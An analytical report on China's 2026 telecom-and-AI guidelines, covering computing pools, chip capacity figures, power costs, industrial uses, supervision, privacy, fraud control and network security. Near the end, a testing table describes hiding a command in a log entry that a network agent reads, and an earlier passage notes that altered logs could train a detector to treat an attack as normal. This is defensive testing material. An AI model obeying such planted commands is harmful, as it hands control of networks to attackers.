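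Listing capacity is also much easier than selling it. In Sichuan, China Mobile first made its computing centres visible to the regional platform, then gave the platform some control over them, and finally began joint sales. CAICT reports that the project connected 540 PFLOPS and offered more than 20 types of computing, but mentions only about ten customers who ordered online. Shenzhen's platform is larger, with 17,000 PFLOPS from more than 130 pools around the country. It helped a start-up train a model on chips in Guizhou, the kind of long-distance match the ministry wants.

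### Why chips are hard to share

Software is the most obvious obstacle. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, while Huawei's chips use a different system. An engineer moving a program between them may have to replace parts of the code, check that the results are still accurate and then make the program run fast enough. Chinese data centres use more than ten types of AI chip, according to China Securities Journal, so a platform with 1,000 free chips may have only 100 that can run a particular customer's program.

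Cloud companies also use different commands for starting a machine, checking its status and reporting a fault. The Action Plan calls for common interfaces, and gateways can translate between systems in the meantime. Translation doesn't solve the commercial problem, since an owner of computing power may prefer to keep its best chips for its own customers and list only what it can't sell.

**Moving data** is getting cheaper. Fang said a 100-gigabit-per-second line between Jinan and Beijing cost over a million yuan a year two years ago and now costs 200,000 to 300,000. At 250,000 yuan a year, or about 29 yuan an hour, the 22 hours needed to send a petabyte would cost about 630 yuan if the customer could rent the line for just that long. A customer that has to rent it for a year pays about 400 times as much. Short rentals, which the ministry is also encouraging, could therefore matter more to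 the pool than further price cuts.

Training a model across several sites is harder than sending the whole job to one of them, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. CAICT describes a trial in which China Telecom and Huawei trained over a network about 100 kilometres long, with a delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Light in fibre takes 1 millisecond to travel that distance and back, so the delay could hardly have been shorter. The result is encouraging for neighbouring cities, but it doesn't show that training would work between places as far apart as Shanghai and Ningxia.

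Combining different chips in one training run is also difficult because they run at different speeds. If half the chips take one second for a step and the other half take two, splitting the work equally leaves the faster chips idle half the time. Software can give the faster chips twice as much work, but it has to adjust the split when the speeds change. The Action Plan aims to train models with trillions of parameters on mixed clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

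Another obstacle is the lack of scheduling protocols that Pan Helin pointed out, according to China Policy. An identifier tells a buyer what a site has. A scheduling protocol would let the buyer's and seller's systems agree on a job. For the lift manufacturer, they would need to settle several points:

- whether all 64 chips are free at the same time and have fast links to one another
- how long the site will hold them while the data arrives
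- whether a more important job can interrupt this one
- how to move the job if the site fails, and who pays for the lost time

The gap Pan pointed out in June seems to have remained. In September, the sector's five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, still listed service-quality standards and rules for connecting computing centres among the documents to be drawn up.

### Selling platforms and models

Many customers would rather not choose chips at all. Task 6 promotes two kinds of cloud service that spare them the choice. The lift manufacturer could buy its computing in any of three ways:

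- With **infrastructure as a service**, the older model, it rents the 64 chips and installs and runs everything itself.
- With **platform as a service**, the operator supplies the chips together with tools for preparing data, training, testing and putting the model into use. The company brings its records and decides what the model should learn.
- With **model as a service**, the company sends questions to a model that the operator already runs and usually pays by the token.

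The computing services initiative would combine these services in platforms that also offer data and finished applications. The ministry also wants operators to host agents in the cloud. A hosted agent could read a fault report for a lift, look up the lift's history and order a part, without the manufacturer running any AI hardware.

Model as a service avoids several problems of pooling. An operator can adapt a popular model to each type of chip once, then send each request to whichever site has spare capacity. The requests are small and independent, so the sites don't have to exchange results. Pooling is therefore likely to work for inference long before it works for training. The operator still can't use chips with too little memory for the model, and some customers won't let their data leave the premises.

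The three big operators each have their own models: China Telecom's Xingchen, China Mobile's Jiutian and China Unicom's Yuanjing. CAICT says the operators sell these mainly for private installation in government, industry, education and health care. All three also have large cloud businesses, and CAICT lists China Telecom's and China Mobile's among the five leaders in China's market for AI computing services, worth over 130 billion yuan in 2025.

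In pay-per-token services, the internet companies seem to be far ahead. In March 2026, ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day, and the official national total was over 140 trillion. If the two counts are comparable, all other providers together handled only a small share. None of the three operators had published a similar figure. These statistics may not include private installations, which would make the operators look weaker than they are.

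A token is also a poor unit for comparing suppliers. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model takes much more computing than one from a small model. The ministry plans to grade computing services under task 17, and it would do better to compare suppliers' prices for the same job done to the same standard.

### What 2,185 EFLOPS amounts to

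The ministry's June explanation puts China's AI computing capacity at 1,882 EFLOPS. China Securities Journal gives the same figure for the end of March, 2.5 times the level a year earlier. In the September speech that 周 reported, vice-minister Yu Xiaohui put capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS. The five-year plan's target is 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, which requires growth of about 44% a year. Capacity had already grown 37% by September, so the target looks within reach.

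The total adds up the speeds of very different chips. The table shows how many of each would produce 2,185 EFLOPS, based on each chip's approximate peak speed at 16-bit precision.

| Chip | Trillion calculations per second | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia B200** | 2,250 | 1.0 million |
| **Nvidia H100** | 989 | 2.2 million |
| **Huawei Ascend 910C** | 750 | 2.9 million |
| **Nvidia A100** | 312 | 7.0 million |
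| **Nvidia H20** | 148 | 14.8 million |

China had computing power equivalent to 1.9 million H100 chips in March and 2.2 million in September. The actual number of chips is probably higher, because many are slower than the H100.

Peak speed can understate how useful a chip is. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under American export limits, has only 15% of the H100's computing speed. But it reads its memory slightly faster, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text. A data centre full of H20s would add little to the national total but could still be very useful for chatbots.

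The numerical precision used to measure capacity can change the total even more. In 2025, 环球网 reported AI capacity of 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024. The March 2026 figure implies about 750 EFLOPS for March 2025. New construction does not explain an eightfold difference over three months. The lower figure most likely uses 32-bit calculations, which AI chips perform much more slowly than lower-precision ones. Comparisons over time or between countries require figures measured at the same precision.

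The total also doesn't show how much computing gets done. If a customer rents all of a centre's chips but uses them only half the time, at 40% of peak speed, the centre delivers 20% of its official capacity. Its owner could truthfully report utilisation of 100%, 50% or 20%, depending on whether the figure measures chips rented, time in use or computing delivered.

### Idle chips during a shortage

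Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, argues that linked clusters would make up for local shortages of computing power. *China veröffentlicht Leitlinien für KI- und digitale Infrastrukturentwicklung* (2026), a report on the state news site china.org.cn, includes his examples, including drawing on underused new data centres in the west. Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) reports his general argument but not the western example.

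There is good evidence that many chips are idle. In its official explanation of the Action Plan, MIIT named low utilisation as one of the problems behind it. CAICT's 2025 report found large differences between centres and singled out those built by local governments and state investment platforms. Xia Lixue, who runs the AI infrastructure company Infinigence (无问芯穹), told China Securities Journal that average utilisation nationwide was below 60%. Fang said that most customers, apart from developers of foundation models, rarely get above 20% in a single business use. He compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days.

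Xia and Fang both sell services meant to fix this, and neither explained how he measured utilisation. Their figures may well be compatible, since Xia's could refer to chips that have been rented and Fang's to how heavily customers use them. None of the figures is specific to the west.

At the same time, large buyers can't get enough chips. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and the company said it missed its spending plan because of the supply of AI chips. Tencent would have had good reason to rent the idle chips if they had suited its work, which suggests that many are too old or slow, have the wrong software, or sit in groups too small for a large model. A local centre with 300 PFLOPS can't train a leading foundation model, however good its connection is.

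Dowson Tong (汤道生), who heads Tencent's cloud business, said that a lot is lost when the chips are in the north and the data is in the south. He considers it especially hard to schedule clusters with different types of chip as one system.

Wang is probably right about sites that have usable chips but too few local customers. These sites could take on fine-tuning, overnight analysis and many chatbot requests from the east. Pooling can't rescue a centre with the wrong equipment, and it could even hurt one if buyers see that they can get better chips elsewhere at the same price.

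Officials may soon be able to tell the two kinds of centre apart, because under the construction plan the communications administrations will run the systems that monitor each region's computing centres. They could publish utilisation by chip type and age, using the same definition everywhere. So far the incentives favour building, because the five-year plan sets a numerical target for capacity but none for utilisation.

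### Two trillion yuan or four

On 9 June 2026, the day before the ministry released the guidelines, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, was drafting the plan with other agencies. Under the plan, state companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and connect them. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

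*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), a note from the policy research firm Trivium China, points out that officials gave the same figure, 2 trillion yuan, when they launched guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. They described it as the total investment that the work would bring about. Trivium also considers the sum small. Bloomberg's sources may still have been describing a new plan, but the matching figure suggests that the plan includes much of what officials had already announced.

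On 31 July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi gave a larger figure, forecasting that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan in new direct* (2026). This comes to 800 billion yuan a year, about ten times Tencent's total capital spending in 2025. The government has not promised to provide the money.

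The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the telecom sector's five-year plan. In that plan, the expected investment by operators and larger internet companies over the same period is 3.8 trillion yuan. This figure covers all information infrastructure, including mobile networks and fibre. Either other investors will pay for much of the computing network, or the NDRC is using a broader definition.

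Money may not be the main limit. Bloomberg's sources said at least 80% of the chips should be Chinese, according to Trivium. Tong said no chip company he deals with can make enough to meet demand. Combining chips from several Chinese makers with older Nvidia ones would also require more of the software work that already makes sharing difficult.

### Electricity and where to use it

The 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS could require nearly 17 gigawatts of power, by a rough estimate. That capacity is equivalent to 9.9 million H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The H100s would draw about 14 gigawatts, and cooling and other losses would account for the rest. Running at full power all year would use about 146 terawatt-hours, or roughly 1.4% of China's electricity consumption in 2025. Newer chips would lower these figures, while less efficient Chinese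 ones could raise them.

China can generate that much, but the power has to reach the data centres. In May 2026 four government bodies called for clustering computing sites and internet connection points in areas rich in renewable energy, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). In July the government's renewable energy plan required new data centres to be planned together with renewable power projects, DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports. The telecom plan encourages storage and direct lines from wind and solar farms. It also calls for new large data centres to use less than 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, down from 1.25 in 2025.

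Cheap electricity in western China saves relatively little on AI computing because the chips are so expensive. Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost 200,000 yuan and last five years. The hardware then costs 4.6 yuan an hour, whether or not anyone uses it. If electricity is 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper in the west, the saving is about 0.5 yuan an hour. Raising utilisation from 60% to 80% would save nearly four times as much, by cutting the hardware cost of each useful hour from 7.6 yuan to 5.7. A western data centre therefore makes economic sense only if it can stay busy.

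The same arithmetic limits how far data centres can adjust their computing to the weather. An owner that switches off its chips when the wind drops saves little on electricity and loses much more in rental income. Moving jobs between regions is more promising, provided another site has spare chips. *Key technologies and practice exploration of AI-empowered computing-power synergy* (2026), by three researchers at a China Mobile institute, describes such a system linking Shanghai, Anhui and Xinjiang. The system forecasts the supply of power and the demand for computing, then schedules work across the three places.

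Chongqing plans to rely on distant computing power on a larger scale. The city's June 2026 plan for an energy and computing hub supports 10,000-chip clusters in Xinjiang that would serve Chongqing's companies. The city wants access to 100 EFLOPS by 2027, as much as the national platform had listed in April 2026.

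## Devices, consumer services and industrial uses

Tasks 10 to 13 cover the products and services that the ministry hopes customers will buy. Faster networks and pooled chips earn money only if customers buy something that uses them. The ministry's explanation names a seller only for consumer services, so the other sellers in the table are inferred from the products.

| Task | Products | Likely seller | Customer |
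|---|---|---|---|
| **10. Devices** | AI phones, computers, home devices and wearables; robots with network modules | Device makers, with connections from operators | Households, factories |
| **11. Consumer services** | Personal assistants, home management, home care, interactive fitness, 3D viewing | Basic telecom operators | Their subscribers |
| **12. Other industries** | Networks combined with industry models; packages for small firms | Operators, with equipment and software companies | Factories, transport bodies, small firms |
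| **13. Public welfare** | Health monitoring, care of the old and the young, classroom tools | Operators and software companies | Hospitals, schools, families |

### AI phones and connected robots

An AI phone has a processor that can run small models, so it can summarise a message without a connection. It can pass harder requests to a data centre. According to GSMA, the international association of mobile operators, AI phones made up 3% of Chinese phone shipments in 2023 and 22% in 2024. In the first quarter of 2025 they outsold conventional smartphones for the first time. Some of these sales are ordinary replacements, since a buyer who wants a better camera gets the AI processor too. The figures don't show how many owners use the AI functions.

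They also depend on what counts as an AI phone. 中国电子报 reports that MIIT and other ministries have launched a national standard, GB/Z 177-2026, that defines AI devices, sorts them into levels and sets out tests. The "Z" marks it as guidance, so makers don't have to follow it.

Local targets vary widely in scale. *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025), a plan from Shanghai's economy commission (上海经信委), aims for at least 10 million each of AI computers, AI phones and newer AI devices by 2027. Dongguan's city government, in a call for projects, asks for 25 prototypes of AI glasses with at least four smart functions by the end of 2026. Both targets count hardware, regardless of whether customers find the functions useful.

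The ministry wants companies to test the modules that connect robots to mobile networks. A China Mobile research manager told the state broadcaster CCTV in July 2026 that the company has a module combining communications, navigation and a SIM-based identity. The company wants to run difficult tasks in the cloud because robots have limited computing power. In June, China Unicom's Beijing branch joined CAICT and several robot makers in setting up a robot communications laboratory, according to a promotional article on 中华网. The laboratory should test whether a robot stops safely when it loses its signal halfway through a job.

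Reliability is a bigger obstacle than the connection. Experts told CCTV that many robots succeed in over 90% of attempts in demonstrations, but real use requires 99% or even 99.9%. A reporting template for a government robot programme gives the example of plugging high-voltage test connectors into battery packs, with at most 15 seconds per operation and a success rate of at least 99%. At 15 seconds per operation, a robot makes 240 attempts an hour. It would fail 24 times an hour at 90% success, two or three times at 99%, and about once every four hours at 99.9%.

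Deng Zigang, a researcher in Hunan, wrote in People's Daily in December 2026 that the technology, business models and uses of humanoid robots were not yet fully mature. He also cited short battery life and dependence on foreign parts as problems. The head of China Telecom's robotics research centre, who is more hopeful, told CCTV that the industry should collect a million hours of good training data in 2026. He expects robot models to improve greatly over the following two years.

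### Assistants from the phone company

Task 11 encourages operators to add AI to services they already sell. For example, an operator can translate or summarize a phone call even if neither person has installed an app, because the audio passes through its network. It could also sell a home camera service that detects when an elderly parent falls and alerts the family.

Telecom operators have some advantages in selling home AI services, because they already bill most households and their technicians install the broadband equipment these services could run on. But a phone maker's assistant can open apps and read the calendar, while an operator's assistant needs the phone maker's cooperation to do so. Internet companies' models also have far more users. Operators will probably find it easier to sell home care, which requires someone to install and repair equipment, than another general chatbot.

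Public acceptance of these services may depend on privacy. A call assistant processes both speakers' words, even if only one signed up for the service, and a care camera records a person at home all day. Running fall detection on a device in the home and sending out only the alarm would reduce the camera's privacy risk.

### How a camera inspects a circuit board

The ministry says industrial uses such as camera inspection already exist. A worked example with assumed figures shows what an operator would be selling.

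A factory makes one circuit board every six seconds, or 12,000 in a 20-hour day. A camera takes four 12-megapixel pictures of each board, lit from a different side each time because reflections from the shiny solder can hide faults. If 4,000 pixels span a board 10 centimetres wide, each pixel covers 0.025 millimetres. A stray bridge of solder 0.2 millimetres wide then spans eight pixels, which is enough for a model to detect.

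At one byte per pixel, the four pictures total 48 megabytes. Lossless compression might halve that to 24 megabytes, or 192 megabits, which the camera would upload every six seconds at an average of 32 megabits per second. Ten such production lines would use most of the capacity of a 5G cell that can receive 400 megabits per second. Over a 100-megabit link, each set of pictures takes about two seconds to arrive, and the model may need another tenth of a second. If the board takes four seconds to reach the gate that removes faulty boards, saving a few milliseconds of latency makes no difference.

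A fixed camera could also use an ordinary cable, which is cheap and reliable. 5G is easier to justify in a factory that often rearranges its lines, or for cameras on cranes and vehicles. An operator can sell the inspection service over either connection, but only 5G brings in mobile revenue.

The model has learned from pictures of good boards and of known faults, such as missing parts. It gives each board a score, and the gate diverts any board above a threshold to a human inspector. Faults are rare, so engineers may also train a model on good boards alone and have it flag anything unusual. In July 2026 China Unicom and other companies began a project in Shanghai to turn experienced workers' unwritten know-how into training data, Xinhua reports.

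The factory has to choose the threshold. Suppose 1% of boards are faulty and an inspector needs 30 seconds to check each one the model flags.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty boards caught** | 98% | 99.5% |
| **Good boards flagged by mistake** | 1% | 5% |
| **Faulty boards missed per day** | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| **Boards to recheck per day** | 236 | 713 |
| **Inspectors' time per day** | 2 hours | 6 hours |

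Checking every board by eye at 10 seconds each would take 33 hours, so both settings save a lot of work. The lower threshold catches about two more faulty boards a day but takes four more hours of labour. At 40 yuan an hour, catching each extra faulty board costs nearly 90 yuan. This is worth paying for a board that controls a car's brakes, but probably not for one in a cheap toy.

Other errors affect many boards at once. A dirty lens, or a new supplier whose parts are a slightly different colour, can make the model flag nearly everything. A worse change could make it miss faults without anyone noticing, so the factory should run a few boards with known faults past the camera every shift. If the connection fails, the gate should treat each board as suspect until the model's results come through again. Inspectors' corrections become training data for the model's next version.

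Measured results from real factories are harder to find. The published results of China Mobile's Hengtong pilot cover network delay but not defects. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the company's staff described a steelworks where a 5G network and an AI safety platform had replaced manual patrols and found hazards earlier, but Xinhua's account has no figures. GSMA's *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases* (2025) collects operators' cases in manufacturing, health care and education. These are useful for ideas, but a collection of best practices can't show how often such projects fail.

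### Packages for small firms

A small manufacturer may have the same inspection problem as a large one but no engineer to choose a camera, train a model and connect both to the production line. The ministry wants operators to offer such firms "network plus AI" in packages and modules. A firm might pay monthly for a broadband line, a camera and a ready-made inspection model, and add a stock-control tool later.

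Suppose a firm spends 200,000 yuan a year on wages for inspection and AI would halve that. A custom system costing 500,000 yuan would take five years to pay for itself, and the product may have changed by then. A package at 4,000 yuan a month would cost 48,000 yuan a year, leaving the firm 52,000 yuan better off from the first year. According to Xinhua, the government's robot programme applies the same idea to humanoid robots, with leasing and payment by results.

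The operator makes money only if many customers can use nearly the same package. If an engineer has to spend two weeks adapting it to each workshop, the operator is doing custom work for the price of a standard package. Customers also take a risk when one company supplies the network line, the camera and the model, because switching to a cheaper line may mean losing the inspection system. The contract should therefore specify who owns the pictures and the trained model.

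Cost is only one of the obstacles to smaller firms adopting AI. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, called in July 2026 for bringing AI and computing power to these firms and lowering the cost, 王 and 张 (2026) report. On 1 December Shanghai's economy commission invited manufacturers of any size to submit their AI needs. It offers free one-to-one advice to those that want AI but don't know what to use it for, who have a separate category. Firms with a specific project must already have the necessary data and digital systems, which many small workshops lack.

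### Hospitals, carers and classrooms

Hospitals provide the best-documented example of AI in public welfare. ZTE and its partners built a language model for Shanghai Tenth People's Hospital that drafts medical check-up reports. According to GSMA, the hospital now produces ten times as many reports a day, and doctors do 70% less manual writing. Neither figure measures errors, so a fair evaluation would have doctors check a random sample of reports for missed or invented findings, and would include the time they spend correcting drafts.

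The hospital system also lets smaller hospitals send check-up data over a dedicated 5G connection to a leading hospital, where specialists review it. This could help rural patients even without the language model, provided the specialists have time. GSMA reports that Fudan University's Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai began by using AI to direct patients to the right department and now uses it to help read scans.

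An operator might supply a classroom with the connection, the screens and an AI model that sets exercises at each pupil's level. The ministry gives no measure of success for education. Comparing what pupils learn with and without the tools would be much more informative than counting equipped classrooms, though counting would be easy.

### Why operators want to sell more than connections

中国信息化周报 (2025) compares operators in the mobile internet era to plumbers, who laid the pipes while other companies built businesses on them. Operators now want to supply AI models and applications too.

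In the first half of 2025, a year before the guidelines came out, China Mobile's revenue from personal customers fell 4.1% to 244.7 billion yuan, while its cloud revenue rose 11.3% to 56.1 billion. The 5.7 billion yuan increase in cloud revenue offset just over half of the decline in personal revenue. Cloud growth had also slowed, from 19.3% a year earlier. China Telecom's AI revenue grew 89% to 6.3 billion yuan, but this was only about 2.5% of its revenue from services.

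Revenue may also overstate how profitable the new business is. Once the network exists, adding a subscriber costs an operator very little, but a factory project needs cameras, chips, software and people on site. If an operator wins a contract for 1 million yuan and pays suppliers 800,000, it reports the full million in revenue but has 200,000 left for its own engineers and profit. An operator that handles the model and maintenance itself could earn more, but would also bear more of the cost when something goes wrong.

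Demand is also uncertain. Shanghai will hold matchmaking events for AI suppliers and manufacturers throughout 2027, which suggests that few factories are seeking out suppliers on their own. Factories that know what their defects or stoppages cost have the strongest reason to pay, but they may prefer a specialist in their own industry to a phone company.

### What the adoption figures count

Industry already appears to use these technologies widely, according to official figures. 中国电子报's *工信部发布《2025年5G工厂典型应用实践》* (2026) reports that an MIIT programme has led to more than 23,000 private 5G networks in industry, a directory of 1,260 "5G factories" and 100 model projects. MIIT says it has met all the programme's targets.

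Under MIIT's 2022 construction guide, a single production line or workshop can qualify as a "5G factory." The definition is based on connecting equipment and using its data, so a 5G factory doesn't necessarily use AI. One company may have several of the 23,000 networks, so they don't represent 23,000 separate factories.

Xinhua reported in July that more than 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" had adopted AI. This is the official term for industrial firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, so the figure leaves out the smallest firms, which the packages are meant for. Xinhua doesn't define adoption, so a company that writes advertisements with a chatbot might count the same as one that inspects every product by camera.

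Other policies also promote AI in factories. Eight government bodies drew up MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which Shanghai cites as a basis for its search for projects. If AI adoption in factories rises by 2028, it will be hard to tell how much the telecom programme contributed.

### Who decides what is "high-value"

The ministry wants more than 30 high-value use cases by 2028, but its explanation doesn't define "high-value" or specify who will choose them. It also doesn't limit them to uses for outside customers, so predicting faults in an operator's own network might qualify. If existing uses such as camera inspection count, the industry may already have met much of the target.

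Other programmes show how the selection might work. For MIIT's collections of typical cases, companies apply and local authorities recommend some of them. In one category, Chongqing's economy commission could recommend at most ten. The National Energy Administration asked companies for proposals, had experts condense them into 51 "high-value scenarios", then invited energy companies to set up pilots. A scenario on that list is a promising type of use, such as drafting plans for the power grid, and can qualify before anyone has shown that it is financially worthwhile. Compiling a list of 30 this way would take a few months of paperwork.

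The robot programme, which MIIT runs with the body that supervises central state-owned companies, is stricter. It aims for more than 100 high-value uses by the end of 2026 and routine deployment in a first group of settings. Its template covers technical thresholds, the number of robots and whether the user will repeat the application elsewhere. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* argues that the quotas and the duty to repeat successful uses make the programme more than another demonstration scheme.

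A demonstration could therefore count under the energy regulator's approach but would not meet the robot programme's aims. Shanghai selects cases to publicise for their economic contribution, strategic value and social benefit, though "strategic value" could cover almost anything. A sensible minimum for the telecom target would be a paying customer, six months of normal use, a result measured against the old method and adoption at a second site.

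### Factories first, then devices and robots

Pan Helin expects large-scale use to begin in "lights-out" factories, which are automated enough to run without people. AI devices and robots would follow, according to China Policy. He also expects operators to earn money by selling networks, models and computing together.

This order is already wrong by number of users, because AI phones outsold conventional ones more than a year before he spoke. The order makes more sense for products that depend on an operator's network. An AI phone works on any ordinary connection, while a company with an automated factory may pay for guaranteed capacity, local computing and maintenance.

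Xu Xiaolan, president of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, expects robots to be adopted in a different order. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Xu said commerce and logistics would use them first and hospitals and homes later, DoNews reports. Xu still expects industry, especially car and electronics plants, to become the main market. One early example is a humanoid robot at a Shenzhen electronics factory that moves circuit boards from a conveyor into a tester, according to 环球网. A fixed robot arm can also do that job, so the humanoid's higher cost is justified only if it does other work between boards.

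## Market supervision, security, testing and standards

As AI makes more decisions in networks and operators sell more kinds of services, MIIT has more to regulate. Tasks 14 to 17 cover supervising the telecom market, protecting networks and their users, testing AI products, and setting standards and grades for them.

### "Governing the network through the network"

Task 14 builds on the slogan 以网管网 ("governing the network through the network"). The ministry wants to supervise telecom companies online and at every stage of their business. The ministry's explanation describes a central system that displays data, assesses trends and warns of risks. The sector's five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, lists the parts: digital files on companies, models that search for signs of rule-breaking, and a big-data platform for the main telecom services that provincial communications administrations can also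 use.

Suppose a call centre has 20 staff and a licence for one province. Its file might contain the licence, annual reports, complaints, its phone numbers and a count of the calls from each. If each person made 150 calls a day, the centre would make about 3,000. If its daily total suddenly rose to 200,000, with most calls going to other provinces, a model would flag the company because it may be renting its numbers to spammers. The provincial administration would then ask for an explanation and could order the company to stop. A flag should only start an inquiry, because the calls might have a legitimate cause, such as a new automated system that reminds patients of hospital appointments.

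The practical case for this is strong because more than 100,000 Chinese companies hold telecom licences, far too many for officials to inspect regularly. The same data could also speed up licensing, where the five-year plan calls for AI to answer applicants' questions and help officials review applications. Shanghai's 15-point plan for its telecom market also includes simpler approvals and clearer prices, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils plan to improve telecom business environment* (2026).

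Parts of the system are still being purchased. In October 2025, the procurement centre of Shanghai's Pudong district invited bids for a platform to manage a pilot that opens up value-added telecom services, such as data hosting. China's telecom regulators listed better governance, fraud control and AI-based cyber defence among their priorities at a meeting in Hefei in November 2026, but the ministry's account includes no results from online supervision.

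Officials could also use the data to influence prices. The five-year plan promises more action against "irrational competition" between operators, which usually means price wars. A regulator that sees every tariff change as it happens could stop an operator from selling below cost to drive out a rival, but it could also discourage ordinary discounts that benefit customers.

### What the regulator may look at

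All the checks on the call centre can be done without listening to calls. China's Telecommunications Regulations let only the police, state security bodies and prosecutors inspect the content of communications, for national security or criminal investigations. The protection seems to extend beyond content, as the national legislature's legal affairs commission objected in 2019 to local rules that let traffic police consult drivers' communication records.

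The Personal Information Protection Law limits state bodies to the data their duties require, but it penalizes them less heavily than companies. A company that seriously breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. A state body mainly faces an order from its superiors to correct the problem, though the officials responsible may also be disciplined.

Critics of state surveillance therefore have grounds for concern even if the ministry starts with business statistics. Officials could later link company files to customers' records, and a central store of these records would attract thieves. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police data on about a billion people. In its explanation, the ministry does not specify which data the new system will hold, for how long, or who may search it. Limiting the system to totals for each company,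 and requiring a separate legal request for data about individuals, would remove much of the risk without weakening the call-centre check.

The five-year plan calls for an agent registry, and for monitoring and security controls throughout an agent's life cycle. If the monitoring logs which services a person's agent contacts, the log could reveal that the person consulted a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer.

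### Detecting intruders

Task 15 names two threats to networks, advanced attacks and abnormal data flows, according to 中国网. Advanced attacks are usually slow and quiet. Intruders steal an engineer's password, move between systems and may stay for months. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers they linked to the Chinese government broke into several US telecom companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. China denied involvement. Chinese operators have to defend against the same methods.

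Ordinary security software detects known malicious programs, which doesn't help much when an intruder uses a genuine password and the engineers' own tools. AI can learn what is normal for each system and flag departures from it. If a customer database usually sends 2 gigabytes to its backup every night, a simple limit on volume would catch a transfer of 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar server. But a thief might take only 100 megabytes a night, and to catch that, the software would have to detect the new destination or connect the transfer with a login at an odd hour.

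A new industry standard, YD/T 6873-2026, covers systems that examine all traffic in a 5G core network. According to *91项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026), a list of telecom standards, it includes collecting and decoding data, detecting threats and searching past traffic. Investigators need past traffic to find out when an intrusion began, but keeping it also creates a record of customers' activity. Since most internet traffic is encrypted, the software often has to rely on addresses, timing and the size of transfers.

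As with fault prediction, false alarms limit how sensitive such a system can be. If it examined a billion connections a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, analysts would get 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. The ministry has published no detection or false-alarm rates, although task 15 calls for continued evaluation of how well AI security works in practice.

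Training data is the other difficulty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), from China Mobile's Guangdong company and CAICT, say operators' data is on the scale of zettabytes, each a billion terabytes. China Telecom's dataset for network AI, which covers security among other subjects, has just over 10 terabytes, according to a promotional article in National Business Daily. The company checks it with about 100 quality measures and expert review. Very little of what an operator records is ready for training, and examples of real attacks are even rarer. Operators can produce more examples by staging attacks, and the five-year plan includes regular exercises on live networks. They also have to protect the training data, because an intruder who can alter the logs could train the system to treat an attack as normal.

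### Spam calls and fraud

The guidelines' fraud-control provisions have firmer legal backing than most of the others. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, requires operators to verify customers' identities, limit the number of SIM cards per person and act on suspicious use. Serious failures can lead to fines of up to 5 million yuan.

An operator can detect many fraudsters from their calling patterns. A SIM card registered yesterday that makes 300 calls, nearly all to strangers and under ten seconds long, is suspicious whatever the caller says. A device that switches between dozens of cards is also suspicious. The operator can warn the person receiving the call, ask the card's owner to prove their identity again, or suspend the number.

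Police reported that they and other authorities blocked 2.75 billion fraudulent calls and 2.28 billion texts in 2023. These totals don't measure how many fraudulent calls got through or how many legitimate ones the filters blocked. If 1% of the blocked calls were legitimate, the filters would have wrongly blocked 27.5 million calls that year.

Wrongly suspending a phone number also does much more harm than putting a text in the wrong folder, because it can lock someone out of a bank account that sends login codes by text. The law requires operators to explain a suspension and hear appeals. Operators could publish the share of suspended numbers they restore after an appeal, which would give a rough minimum for the error rate without helping fraudsters.

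The five-year plan calls for an anti-fraud language model and for research on software that combines several types of data. A model that reads call transcripts could recognise a caller who poses as a police officer and demands a money transfer, even if the calling pattern looks normal. An operator running such a model would have to process the content of private calls. If the model ran on the phone instead, with the owner's consent, the conversation would stay on the device, though the other person on the call might still object. The plan also mentions an AI anti-fraud assistant but does not specify where it would run.

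### Testing equipment and agents before they go on sale

Task 15 also calls for checks on the functions, performance and risks of AI-equipped network devices and network agents. According to the extract on 中国网, these checks should help the products reach the market. That wording suggests the checks are meant to help manufacturers as much as to screen products, and it leaves unclear whether a product must pass them.

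China already requires a network-access licence for phones, radio equipment and devices that connect networks before anyone may use them on public networks. The manufacturer submits either a quality certificate or a test report from an approved laboratory, and MIIT has 60 days to decide. The largest routers and switches also need a security test or certificate under the Cybersecurity Law.

The ministry could add AI tests to this procedure for equipment. The five-year plan includes a commitment to revise the licensing system and the list of equipment with AI in mind, which suggests the ministry may do this. The procedure suits agents less well, because one agent may control devices from several manufacturers, and the damage it can do depends on what the operator lets it control. Approving an agent together with a list of permissions would make more sense than licensing it like a phone model.

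Besides diagnosing faults correctly, an agent or AI device should cope with conditions that engineers can create on a test network:

| Possible failure | Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeying an attacker** | Hide a command in a log entry that the agent reads | It ignores the command and reports it |
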